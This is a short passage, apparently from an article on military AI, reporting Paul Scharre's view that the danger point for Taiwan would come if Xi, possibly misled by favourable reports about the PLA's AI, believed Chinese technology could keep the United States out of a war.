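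Scharre thinks the critical point for Taiwan would come if Xi believed China's technology could keep the United States out of the war. Xi has told the PLA to be ready to take the island by 2027. Scharre doubts it will be ready, but a leader who received only favourable reports about the PLA's AI might not share that doubt.
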